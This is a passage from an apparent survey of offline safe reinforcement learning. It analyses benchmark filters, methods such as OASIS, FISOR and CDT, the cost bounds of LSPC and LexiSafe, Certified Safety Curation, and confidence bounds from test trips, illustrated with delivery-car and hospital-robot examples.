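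The benchmark results do not cover logs that contain no complying episodes. BC-Safe, which imitates only the episodes that comply with the limit, has a score on all 38 tasks in the benchmark's main table and on the eight tasks that Chemingui and colleagues tested at a limit of 5. The logs must therefore have contained complying episodes at those limits, and the violations at stricter limits happened despite these examples.

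## What happens in states the logged data covers thinly or not at all?

When a log contains few good examples, most offline methods incur more constraint cost. It is much less clear how they behave when conditions change, because the main experiments run each policy in the simulator that produced its log. Chemingui and colleagues list states and actions missing from the log as the first challenge of offline safe learning. Researchers have mostly studied that challenge by removing or altering logged episodes, which changes what the policy can learn but not the environment in which it is tested.

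### Fewer logged trips

The DSRL benchmark includes filters that make its logs harder to learn from, one of which reduces the number of episodes. A smaller log loses rare situations first, and these are often the dangerous ones. Suppose that in the delivery firm's log, a lorry reverses out of a yard into the car's path on one trip in 2,000. The full log of 10,000 trips would contain about five such events, but a random tenth of it would have a 61 per cent chance of containing none. Ordinary following and braking would still appear thousands of times.

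Liu and colleagues found that most algorithms had lower costs when trained on more data. The amount of data noticeably affected the safety of BCQ-Lag and constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ), while the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) handled sparse logs well. This may be because BCQ-Lag and CPQ rely on a cost critic and CDT doesn't. But that explanation is incomplete, since BEAR-Lag also has a cost critic and Liu and colleagues don't single it out as sensitive to the amount of data. They plotted averages over groups of tasks, so the results don't show on how many tasks a smaller log pushed a method over its cost limit.

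### Logs without fast, safe trips

A second filter removes episodes according to their total reward and total cost. It produced the "tempting" logs of the previous section, which lack high-reward episodes in the low-cost half of the range and usually led to high costs on the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. The delivery firm's log would then contain slow, careful trips and fast, dangerous ones, but no complete trip that was both fast and safe for the policy to learn from.

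Liu and colleagues also made the opposite change, removing the high-reward episodes from the high-cost half. Policies trained on these logs tended to incur lower costs, even though the logs contained less data than the originals. Missing data therefore doesn't always make a policy more dangerous. If the missing episodes were fast and unsafe, the policy is less likely to learn that behavior.

DSRL's filters don't remove particular states in either version. A slow, safe trip and a fast, dangerous one may pass through the same junctions, so a tempting log can still cover most of the original places and traffic situations. To test a policy in states missing from the log, one could delete every line recorded at one junction, train on the rest, and then run the policy through that junction.

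### Dangerous trips labelled as safe

The third filter simulates misleading luck, like the hospital robot's on its five corridor trips. It selects some high-cost episodes, lowers their recorded cost below the limit and raises their recorded reward. Liu and colleagues tested logs with 0, 1, 5 and 10 per cent such outliers.

A small share of wrong labels can have a large effect on a method that selects episodes by their labels. Suppose 900 of 1,000 trips are reckless and 100 are careful, and the filter relabels 10 per cent of the reckless ones as safe. A policy that imitates only the trips labelled safe would then learn from 190 trips, of which 90, or 47 per cent, are reckless.

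Several algorithms deteriorated sharply in the experiments. The clearest case was CPQ, whose reward fell substantially while its cost rose on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. CPQ uses its cost critic to decide which actions count towards future reward, so falsely low cost estimates can corrupt its reward estimates too.

### OASIS: generating a better log

If the mixture of episodes is the problem, one remedy is to change it before training. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) first tried giving more weight to episodes with high reward and low cost. This worked when the log covered the full range of rewards and costs, but it worked poorly on tempting logs because reweighting cannot add missing episodes.

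OASIS (short for "conditional distribution shaping") therefore generates new data:

1. It trains a diffusion model on short stretches of logged driving, each labelled with its total reward and total cost. The model learns to produce sequences of states that match a requested reward and cost.
2. It trains a second model to work out which action leads from one state to the next, and two more to predict the reward and cost of a step.
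3. It picks a state from the log and asks the diffusion model for a stretch that starts there, with a cost within the limit.
4. It uses the other models to fill in the actions, rewards and costs.
5. It trains BCQ-Lag on the generated data in place of the original log.

At each noise-removal stage of step 3, the diffusion model estimates the noise twice, once with the request and once without, and combines the estimates:

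$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+w\,\left(\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}\right)$$

A larger guidance weight w makes the generated stretch follow the request more closely. In a task where a car-like robot drives in a circle, requesting low cost produced data concentrated inside the safety boundary, while requesting high reward moved the data closer to the edge of the circle, where the robot earns more.

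Like methods with a cost critic, OASIS can combine the good parts of different trips.

### Results on tempting logs

Yao and colleagues tested nine methods on six Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, with tempting logs and a cost limit of 20. One baseline was BCQ-Lag trained on data from a conditional variational autoencoder, a simpler generator than the diffusion model.

| Method | Tasks within the limit, of 6 | Average normalized cost | Highest normalized cost |
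|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS | 6 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| FISOR | 5 | 0.5 | 2.52 |
| CPQ | 2 | 1.5 | 3.16 |
| COptiDICE | 2 | 2.3 | 3.87 |
| BCQ-Lag with the simpler generator | 1 | 1.8 | 3.31 |
| CDT | 1 | 2.4 | 7.56 |
| Imitation of the whole log | 0 | 2.7 | 3.48 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0 | 3.2 | 5.19 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0 | 4.4 | 8.44 |

Comparing OASIS with BCQ-Lag is most informative because both use the same learning algorithm. BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on every task when trained on the tempting log and on none when trained on OASIS's data. The simpler generator helped much less, so generating data is not enough if the data doesn't match what was requested.

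CDT was robust to small, sparse logs in the benchmark's test, but not to tempting logs, which lack fast, safe episodes. Its normalized cost, averaged over three limits, was within the limit on four of these six tasks with the full logs and on one with the tempting logs. On DroneRun, that cost rose from 0.79 with the full logs to 7.56 with the tempting logs.

FISOR aims for zero violations whatever the cost limit, so its raw costs can be compared across experiments. On DroneRun with the full log, its cost per episode was about 3 points in Zheng and colleagues' test and 13 in Chemingui and colleagues' test. With the tempting log, it rose to 50. On the other five tasks, its cost was 3 points or less even with the tempting log. Yao and colleagues criticize FISOR's low rewards with that log, and OASIS earned clearly more reward on four of the six tasks.

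OASIS exceeded the cost limit in at least one of its three training runs on each of two tasks, DroneRun and CarCircle. Its normalized cost was 0.79 ± 0.54 on DroneRun and 0.89 ± 0.59 on CarCircle. If every run had met the limit, these standard deviations could not have exceeded about 0.37 and 0.20. The reward on DroneRun was also only 13 per cent of the best reward in the log.

Yao and colleagues describe the method as robust to the number of noise-removal steps. All the costs they report stayed within the limit, but they varied a lot, with no consistent trend as the number of steps increased. With 10, 20 and 40 steps, normalized cost was 0.16, 0.79 and 0.00 on BallRun and 0.72, 0.45 and 0.99 on BallCircle.

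The OASIS paper also reports that the method needs very little data, citing a BallCircle test in which BCQ-Lag learned a good policy from a generated log less than 2 per cent the size of the original. That percentage counts only the data the generator produced, not the data used to train the generator. The baselines in the same test learned from small samples of the original log. The result shows that BCQ-Lag can learn a good policy from a small, well-chosen log, but it doesn't show that OASIS works when the firm has recorded only a few trips.

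### What generated data cannot add

Everything OASIS generates comes from models trained on the log. In the hospital robot's log, no corridor trip has a collision, so the cost model would predict a cost of 1 for the corridor. OASIS could then generate thousands of corridor trips and label them as safe. The extra trips would make the mistaken estimate look better supported without making it more accurate.

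Yao and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy can exceed its limit:

$$C_\pi-\kappa\ \le\ \frac{2\,c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\times\,(\text{sum of the errors})$$

Here c_max is the highest possible cost of one step. The errors measure how far the generated states are from those the best permitted policy would visit, how inaccurately the method fills in actions, and how far the final policy departs from the generated data. With a maximum cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so the errors would have to total at most 0.005 to guarantee an excess of at most 1 point.

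The first of these errors is the hardest to control. The proof assumes that the diffusion model closely matches how often the best permitted policy visits each state, but there is little reason to expect a close match when the log has important gaps. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to achieve zero violations with imperfect examples.

### Recovering from dangerous states

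Mistakes in a log can also be useful. If some drivers got too close to another vehicle and then backed off, a policy can learn from them how to recover.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether FISOR's objective for infeasible states helps by giving every logged action in those states a training weight of zero. The policy then learned only from states that FISOR classified as feasible.

| Task | Normalized cost, FISOR | Normalized cost without the infeasible objective |
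|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 |

Cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18, and five of the six policies exceeded the limit. On CarGoal2, cost rose from about 3 points per episode to 55, against a limit of 10. Zheng and colleagues attribute the violations to the policies not having learned how to recover.

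FISOR's objective favors safer actions only before a violation occurs. It gives a violation a score of 25, the highest possible value. Once the robot is inside a hazard, the worst violation from that point on is 25 whatever it does next, so with exact values every action gets the same score and the same training weight. Training therefore doesn't favor leaving the hazard over staying in it. FISOR copies what the logged robots did, so the robot gets out quickly only if they usually did.

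The experiment shows the value of logged recovery behaviour, but it does not measure how FISOR acts in states missing from the log. The log contained many dangerous states, and the researchers only excluded them from the policy's training. The feasibility critic still trained on those states, and the policy could use the critic to choose among candidate actions. In a state missing from the log, the critic would have no examples either.

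Zheng and colleagues also plot FISOR's paths from several starting points in a small navigation problem. A simulated robot that starts at an infeasible point first leaves the dangerous region and then heads for its goal. The plots illustrate the intended behaviour but don't include costs to compare with those from ordinary starting points.

### When the environment changes

A direct test of environmental change would involve training a policy on one log, measuring its cost in the original simulator, then changing the simulator and measuring the cost again. The main experiments on DSRL, FISOR, FOCAL and OASIS do not make this comparison for changes in traffic density, sensor noise or the way the car moves.

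Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks place obstacles at random in each episode, so a policy regularly encounters layouts that are not in the log. But the same random process generated the logged layouts, so these tasks test the policy on new layouts from the same distribution. They don't test it on larger changes, such as twice as many hazards.

DSRL has a separate log for each of its nine driving tasks, which differ in road difficulty and traffic density. A researcher could use these logs to test the effect of a change in traffic density by training a policy on sparse traffic and running it in dense traffic on the same type of road. The published scores are for policies tested at the same density as their training data.

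Research on offline learning without a cost limit offers a template for such tests. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) trains policies with a method called DROCO, then tests them after changing how a simulated robot moves or the shape of its body.

| Mild change | Loss of reward, DROCO | Loss of reward, OTDF | Loss of reward, IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
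| How the robot moves | 19.3% (from 67.4 to 54.4) | over 50% | over 50% |
| The shape of its body | 42.1% | 62.4% | 78.9% |

Even mild changes greatly reduced the policies' performance. The conditions were fairly favourable, because DROCO had already learned from similar differences between the environments that supplied its training data.

Safety costs have to be measured separately because they cannot be calculated from these reward figures. On an icy road, a delivery car that slows down loses reward without hitting anything, while one that keeps its usual speed may earn its full reward on most trips and collide on the others.

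### Wrong sensor readings

A policy can also violate constraints when its sensors misreport a familiar situation. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that the optimal policies for many safe reinforcement learning problems become unsafe under small, deliberately chosen errors in what they observe. The paper covers safe reinforcement learning in general, so it does not establish how often policies trained from logs have this weakness.

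One of its attacks uses the errors that maximize cost, and another uses those that maximize reward. The second was strong and hard to notice. Suppose an attacker makes the vehicle ahead appear three metres further away than it is. The delivery car follows more closely and arrives slightly earlier. Someone who monitors only travel times would see an improvement while the risk of a collision rises.

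A check for unfamiliar states could miss this attack. The false reading may describe an ordinary situation that the logged data covers well, so the policy chooses an action that would be sensible there but is dangerous where the car actually is.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who cannot see inside the controller. The attacker uses recorded demonstrations to train a substitute policy, a model of how observations change, and a score for unsafe observations. The attacker then uses all three to predict which small error in the current observation will lead to the most dangerous next observation.

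The paper also identifies a problem with measuring damage by total episode cost. An attack may end the episode early, for example by making a robot fall over, and so leave less time for costs to accumulate. The paper therefore also reports the share of steps with a violation:

$$\text{violation rate}=\frac{\text{total cost of all episodes}}{\text{total number of steps}}$$

Suppose each violation adds 1 to an episode's cost and the limit is 15. Before the attack, a typical episode has 20 violations in 1,000 steps. After it, the robot falls at step 100, ending the episode with 10 violations. Normalized cost drops from 1.33 to 0.67, so the policy now appears to meet its limit, even though the violation rate has risen from 2 to 10 per cent of steps. Any test of changed conditions would need the normalized cost, the violation rate and the share of episodes that ended early.

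### Does staying near the log keep a policy safe?

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is more optimistic, arguing that offline learning can produce approximately safe policies by itself. Because training is pessimistic about anything outside the log, it favors policies that stay in situations where the data continues. If the log contains only careful trips, staying close to them is fairly safe.

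DSRL's logs include many costly episodes, so staying close to them doesn't protect a policy from violating constraints. The paper's experiments also change the reward but not the environment. If the environment changes, for example when a road ices over, a car may slide out of the states covered by the logs even though its policy was trained to stay in them.

Another approach is to train the policy to return to familiar states after it leaves them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) aims to do this and to discourage unfamiliar actions. However, familiar states can also violate a safety limit. For example, following another vehicle too closely may be very common in a driving log, so the correction could lead the policy back to doing so.

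Some unfamiliar states are new combinations of familiar parts. The delivery car's log may include a particular road and a particular traffic pattern, but never the two together. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that proposed "state decoupling" as a framework for safe offline learning. If a method can separate the features that affect progress from those that affect danger, it may recognize each part even when the combination is new. This would not help with a hazard that never appears in the log.

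### What the policy computes in an unfamiliar state

A neural network produces an output for any numerical input. For a state unlike those in its training data, the output depends on how the network extrapolates, and nothing marks it as less reliable.

CPQ's detector would not solve this even if it were kept running after deployment, because it checks whether an action is normal for a given state, not whether the state itself is normal. If a state occurs only once in a million lines of the log and the driver braked, braking accounts for 100 per cent of the logged actions in that state, even though the log has only one example of what happens next.

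FISOR samples 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest predicted violation. In an unfamiliar state, both the diffusion model that generates the candidates and the critic that scores them are extrapolating. Choosing the lowest prediction can then favor actions whose violations the critic underestimates. Suppose every candidate truly leads to a violation with a value of 5, and the critic's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4. The lowest of the 16 predictions will be about −2 on average, which FISOR would treat as safe. In practice, errors for similar actions tend to be correlated, so the effect is usually smaller. But if the critic makes the same error for every candidate, sampling more of them does not reduce that error.

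FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, becomes more cautious as its estimate of danger rises, regardless of how much data supports that estimate. If the critic wrongly gives an unfamiliar state a value of −1, which indicates safety, FOCAL is at its least cautious. It samples from its full range of actions and executes the one with the highest estimated reward among those it considers safe.

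FISOR and FOCAL have no rule for stopping or asking for help, even if every candidate action appears dangerous. CPQ and COptiDICE also lack such a rule.

A stopping rule would need a detector that flags unfamiliar states with very few false alarms. A 20-minute trip with ten decisions a second has 12,000 decisions. If the detector raised one false alarm per 10,000 decisions, it would interrupt about 70 per cent of ordinary trips. To interrupt no more than 5 per cent of trips, it could raise only about one false alarm per 234,000 decisions. A more sensitive detector would produce degenerate safety, keeping the car safe mainly by preventing it from making deliveries.

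The policy also needs somewhere safe to stop. A delivery car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause the collision that stopping was meant to prevent. This is easier for the hospital robot, which can usually wait where it is and call staff, as long as the detector reacts before the robot reaches the side door.

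## Can violations be predicted or bounded before deployment?

A firm can estimate a new policy's cost from its log, but the estimate is least reliable where the policy departs from what the drivers did. Some published bounds on the cost depend on conditions the firm cannot check. Another guarantee needs only 200 labelled trips, but it applies to the training data, not to the policy.

### Tuning without a simulator

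Many methods have settings that determine whether the policy stays within its limit. Liu and colleagues chose their settings in the simulator. Without a simulator, the delivery firm would have to test every candidate policy in a car on the road.

Access to a simulator can help the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) stay within its cost limit. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) tested CDT on fifteen DSRL tasks with limits of 20 or 25 cost points per episode. CDT met the limit on five tasks when its target cost was set to the limit, and on seven when they tried several targets in the simulator and kept the safest one for each task. A firm with only logged data could not tell which target was safest.

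On the other eight tasks, no target was low enough. On CarGoal1, trying targets as low as a fifth of the limit reduced the actual cost only from 40.9 to 37.8 points.

### Estimating a policy's cost from the log

**Off-policy evaluation** uses data produced by other policies to estimate how a policy would perform. The two main approaches take the tools that offline methods use in training and apply them to a finished policy.

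Fitted Q evaluation trains a new cost critic on the log with the Bellman equation, then averages its predictions over the starting states. If the firm reserves part of the log for this critic, the critic will still have errors, but not the ones that the policy learned to exploit. Splitting the log also reduces coverage, since half of the hospital robot's log would contain only two or three corridor trips.

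Importance weighting reweights the logged trips to match the new policy's choices, then averages their costs. For the robot policy that takes the corridor on 60 per cent of trips, the weights are 30 for a corridor trip and 0.41 for a main-hall trip.

In this simple example, both approaches give the same estimate, which depends on how many of the five logged corridor trips happened to include a collision.

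| Collisions in the five corridor trips | Probability | Estimated cost of the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1 |
| 1 | 41% | 7 |
| 2 | 20% | 13 |
| 3 or more | 6% | 19 or more |

The true cost is 7. The estimate is right on average, but one log in three would lead the firm to accept the policy under a limit of 5. Comparing several candidate policies would not reveal the mistake, because every estimate would use the same five trips.

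The weights do at least give a warning. A common measure of how much data an estimate really uses is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{250^2}{4{,}541}\approx 14$$

The 250 logged trips are therefore worth about 14 trips by the new policy.

The two approaches fail differently when the log doesn't contain an action. Suppose the delivery car's new policy overtakes on the bend on 30 per cent of trips, and no driver in the log ever did. The weighted trips then represent only the other 70 per cent, so the estimate leaves out the cost of the trips with overtaking. Fitted Q evaluation does include a cost for overtaking, but the critic extrapolates it, and it may be far too low.

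Kim and colleagues measured errors in predicted reward, but the accuracy of reward estimates doesn't show how accurate cost estimates are. Wu and colleagues tested cost estimates, but from an algorithm that was still collecting data.

Haroon and Fleming trained networks on full cost labels to predict future cost, repeated the training with three random seeds, and used each result to rank the same 5,000 logged steps. They then compared the top 50 steps from each ranking. Depending on the task, two of these lists shared on average only 31 to 67 per cent of their combined steps. The comparison measures disagreement rather than error, since networks can agree on a wrong answer, but it suggests that an offline cost estimate for a single step can depend heavily on the random seed.

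### The bound for LSPC

Some papers try to bound the violation mathematically. LSPC, the method of Koirala and colleagues, first trains a cautious policy to imitate low-cost logged actions. It then looks for reward among the actions that this policy is likely to generate. Their first bound on cost is:

$$C_\pi-\kappa\ \le\ \frac{2\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_1}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_2}{2}}\right)$$

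Here c_max is the highest possible cost of one step, ε₁ limits how far the final policy may diverge from the cautious one, and ε₂ limits how far the cautious policy may diverge from the best permitted one. The firm could estimate the first divergence on logged states, but not the second, because it does not know the best permitted policy.

The bound is also very loose. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step and both divergences at 0.01, it allows an excess of 2,828 points, although the discounted total cost cannot exceed 100. To guarantee an excess of at most 1 point, both divergences would have to be about one billionth.

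A second result gives the rate at which the excess shrinks as the log grows. In the worst case, the data needed increases with the inverse fourth power of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. Koirala and colleagues expect better rates in practice. At the most favourable end of their range, halving the error takes four times as much.

This result requires the log to contain at least some safe data. It also requires the divergence to behave regularly enough for its average over the log to settle down as the log grows. Neither condition seems demanding, but two other parts of the argument are harder to accept:

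- The result describes a learner that minimizes its divergence from the best permitted policy in the logged states. A real learner cannot do this directly because it does not know that policy.
- The derivation replaces an average over the states that the best policy visits with an average over the logged states. It justifies this by noting that the ratio between the two sets of visits averages 1, but that is not enough.

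Suppose, for example, that the best policy spends 20 per cent of its time in a part of the hospital that makes up 2 per cent of the log. The ratio is 10 there and 0.82 elsewhere, which averages 1 over the log. If the learned policy differs from the best one only in that part of the hospital, by 0.5, the average difference over the log is 0.01, but the true figure, averaged over the best policy's visits, is 0.1, which is ten times larger. The derivation therefore omits the effect of poor coverage, and its rate can't guarantee safety for a log with important gaps.

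### The bound for LexiSafe

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, keep coverage in their bound. Their method trains one policy network in two phases. The first minimizes estimated cost, and the second maximizes estimated reward with a Lagrange multiplier on cost. Apart from logarithmic factors and an unstated constant, the number of logged steps needed to keep the excess cost below ε is:

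$$N\ \approx\ \frac{c_{\max}^2\,M\,d\,L}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}$$

M is the coverage coefficient, d is the number of network parameters and L is the number of layers. A matching formula applies to reward, and the log must meet the larger of the two requirements.

Halving the tolerated error takes only four times as much data here. The table compares the two rates, assuming 10,000 trips are enough to guarantee an excess of at most 4 points.

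| Tolerated excess | Trips needed at LSPC's worst-case rate | Trips needed at LexiSafe's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 points | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| 1 point | 2,560,000 | 160,000 |

The starting figure of 10,000 is generous. For a network with 100,000 parameters and three layers, a coverage coefficient of 30, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated excess of 1 point, the formula gives 9 × 10¹⁴ logged steps if the unstated constant is 1. That is nearly three million years of driving at ten steps a second.

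Like the guarantee of Hong and colleagues, LexiSafe's requires the log to cover every policy under consideration, and it assumes that the critic's family of functions contains every policy's true cost function. When a firm ranks several kinds of cost, such as collisions above traffic offences, LexiSafe adds a training phase for each, and the data requirement for cost grows in proportion to the number of phases.

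Another limitation is that the proof bounds the cost of the policy at the end of the first phase, but the firm would deploy the policy at the end of the second, for which the proof bounds only reward. Yang and colleagues assume that this second policy remains safe because the first phase has already minimized the same cost and the multiplier penalizes high-cost actions. They suggest setting the multiplier with a cost estimate from a random batch of the log. Without a correction, this estimate reflects the cost of the drivers' behaviour rather than the new policy's.

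Like the theorems for constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ), these results can help explain what makes a policy's cost hard to control, but they don't give the delivery firm a usable number.

### Certified Safety Curation, step by step

Haroon and Fleming obtain a usable number by guaranteeing something easier. They bound the share of unsafe trips in the data that a policy imitates, where an unsafe trip is one whose total cost exceeds the limit. For the delivery firm, the procedure would be:

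1. Show someone pairs of short clips from the log and record which clip in each pair looks safer.
2. Train a network to give each state a safety value, so that the safer clip in a pair tends to have the higher total.
3. Score every logged trip by the average value of its states.
4. Draw 200 trips at random from the log and have someone judge whether each one exceeded the limit.
5. Use those 200 judgments to choose a threshold score.
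6. Train a policy to imitate the trips above the threshold.

Step 5 is the calibration. In the main experiments, the target was for at most 25 per cent of the selected trips to be unsafe, with at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection that exceeds this limit. The firm begins with the strictest threshold, which keeps the 15 per cent of trips with the highest scores. In a log of 10,000 trips, that is 1,500 trips, about 30 of which will be among the 200 that someone has judged.

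Suppose 4 of those 30 exceeded the limit. If more than a quarter of the 1,500 were unsafe, the chance of finding 4 or fewer would be just under 10 per cent, so the threshold passes. With 5 unsafe trips, the chance would be about 20 per cent and the threshold would fail. The firm tries progressively looser thresholds until one fails, then keeps the last one that passed. Because the order is fixed in advance and testing stops at the first failure, the overall risk of a false certificate stays at 10 per cent.

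If the first threshold fails, the procedure still returns a cautious selection of trips for the policy to imitate, but labels it uncertified.

### What "distribution-free" covers

The guarantee is "distribution-free" because it holds however costs vary between trips and however accurate the safety scores are. It requires only that the 200 trips be drawn at random from the log and judged correctly. If the scores are useless, the top 15 per cent will contain about the same proportion of unsafe trips as the rest of the log, so a log with many unsafe trips will usually fail the test.

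Haroon and Fleming checked this by repeating the draw 2,000 times for each combination of task, seed and sample size. At most 7.8 per cent of draws produced a false certificate, within the permitted 10 per cent.

That limit applies to all draws, including those that produce no certificate, so an issued certificate does not necessarily have a 90 per cent chance of being correct. On the Ant velocity task, fewer than 1 per cent of draws led to a certificate, but almost all of those certificates were false. The firm should therefore also estimate how often the procedure would certify its log. Haroon and Fleming give a formula for this, which the firm can also use to work out how many judgments to collect. On PointGoal1, 200 judgments give a 66 per cent chance of a certificate, and about 360 would raise it to 90 per cent.

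The certificate doesn't limit the policy's cost. On the swimming task, only 14.5 per cent of the selected trips were unsafe, well within the target, but the policies that imitated them averaged 59 cost points against a limit of 20. Copying errors can cause this, as with BC-Safe. The certificate also doesn't cover trips outside the log, and when the limit is 25, it counts trips that cost 26 and 260 points as equally unsafe.

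### The comparison on fifteen tasks

The fifteen tasks were the five velocity tasks and ten navigation and circling tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit.

| Method | Safety information it needs | Tasks within the limit, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated filter | Clip comparisons and 200 judged trips | 12 |
| BC-Safe | A correct judgment of every trip | 12 |
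| Filter trained only on judged trips | 200 judged trips | 11 |
| CDT, safest target for each task | The cost of every step | 7 |
| CPQ | The cost of every step | 4 |
| COptiDICE | The cost of every step | 2 |
| Imitation of safe segments | Safety labels for short segments | 2 |

The calibrated filter matched BC-Safe with far less information. But the procedure certified its selection on only four of the fifteen tasks, so eight of its twelve successes came from uncertified selections. Its rewards were also sometimes very low. On PointButton1, it earned an unscaled reward of −0.10, compared with 7.45 for imitating the whole log, so its safety there looks degenerate.

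The poor result for safe segments shows why the filter selects whole trips. A segment in which the car races towards a queue has no cost until the last moment, so it can count as safe. Haroon and Fleming explain that cutting trips into segments breaks up the sequences of actions that avoid danger.

The method needs less tuning than most. With all settings unchanged, it met the limit on five further tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym. Certified data also helped CDT, which met the limit in all 36 runs on data selected from the four certified tasks. On CarGoal1, its cost fell from 37 to 7 points, but its reward also fell, from 26 to 7.5. With a looser target of 40 per cent unsafe trips, CDT met the limit on only 14 of 24 selections.

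All the clip comparisons and judgments in these experiments came from the benchmark's cost function. Haroon and Fleming simulated labelling errors but did not test the method with human judges.

### Sixty test trips without a violation

The firm can bound the risk of the policy itself by running the finished policy and counting how many trips exceed the limit. Suppose the policy completes 60 test trips without a violation. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 4.9 per cent. The firm can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is below about 5 per cent.

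One violation in the 60 trips would raise the bound to 7.7 per cent. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, the firm would need 299 trips without a violation.

The 60 trips must be made by the new policy, so the firm needs either a faithful simulator or a willingness to take the risk. If the true violation rate is 4.9 per cent, 60 trips will produce about three violations on average. The bound also covers only how often the cost exceeds the limit, not by how much. If 4.9 per cent of trips cost 200 points each, they alone add nearly 10 points to the average.

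The firm can't use the same 60 trips both to choose a policy and to support the 5 per cent bound for it. A policy with a true violation rate of 5 per cent has a 4.6 per cent chance of completing 60 trips without a violation. If the firm tests ten such policies separately, there is a 38 per cent chance that at least one completes its 60 trips without a violation.

Haroon and Fleming applied a similar calculation to simulated episodes pooled across the fifteen tasks. The upper bound on the share of episodes over the limit was 22.4 per cent for policies from the calibrated filter and 62.7 per cent for imitation of the whole log. A method can therefore keep its average cost within the limit on most tasks while the bound allows more than one episode in five to exceed the limit.

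### When deployment differs from the test

The 5 per cent bound holds only if deployment trips come from the same distribution as the test trips. Suppose the firm made all 60 trips on dry roads, and 30 per cent of its winter trips will be on ice. The test bounds the violation rate on dry roads at 4.9 per cent, but the rate on ice could be as high as 100 per cent. The overall bound is 0.7 × 4.9 + 0.3 × 100 ≈ 33 per cent.

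Reweighting helps if the test included some icy trips and the firm knows how common they will be. Suppose 6 of the 60 trips were on ice, none of the 60 had a violation, and half of all winter trips will be on ice. The firm can calculate a separate bound for each condition, allowing a 2.5 per cent chance of error in each. The bounds are 46 per cent for ice and 6.6 per cent for dry roads, which average 26 per cent. The guarantee is valid again, but more than five times as loose, because only six test trips were on ice.

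If the firm doesn't know the new mixture, it can assume a maximum size for the shift. One way is to assume a limit on how much the odds of a violation (violating trips per safe trip) can rise. The table shows how this changes the bound from 60 clean trips, and how many clean trips would restore a bound of 5 per cent.

| Largest assumed increase in the odds | Bound after 60 clean trips | Clean trips needed for a 5% bound |
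|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 59 |
| 2 times | 9.3% | 116 |
| 4 times | 17% | 230 |
| 10 times | 34% | 571 |

Haroon and Fleming give high-reward trips more weight in training, and the same arithmetic applies. If each trip's weight ranges from about 0.37 to 2.7, the odds of an unsafe trip can rise by a factor of 7.4, and a certified unsafe share of 25 per cent could become 71 per cent. For a wider range of weights, from 0.14 to 7.4, they estimate that certifying the weighted share directly would take about 6,700 judged trips instead of 200.

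The 60 dry trips contain no information about how the car handles a frozen road, so the firm would have to use other evidence, such as weather records and braking tests on ice, to decide how large an increase to assume.
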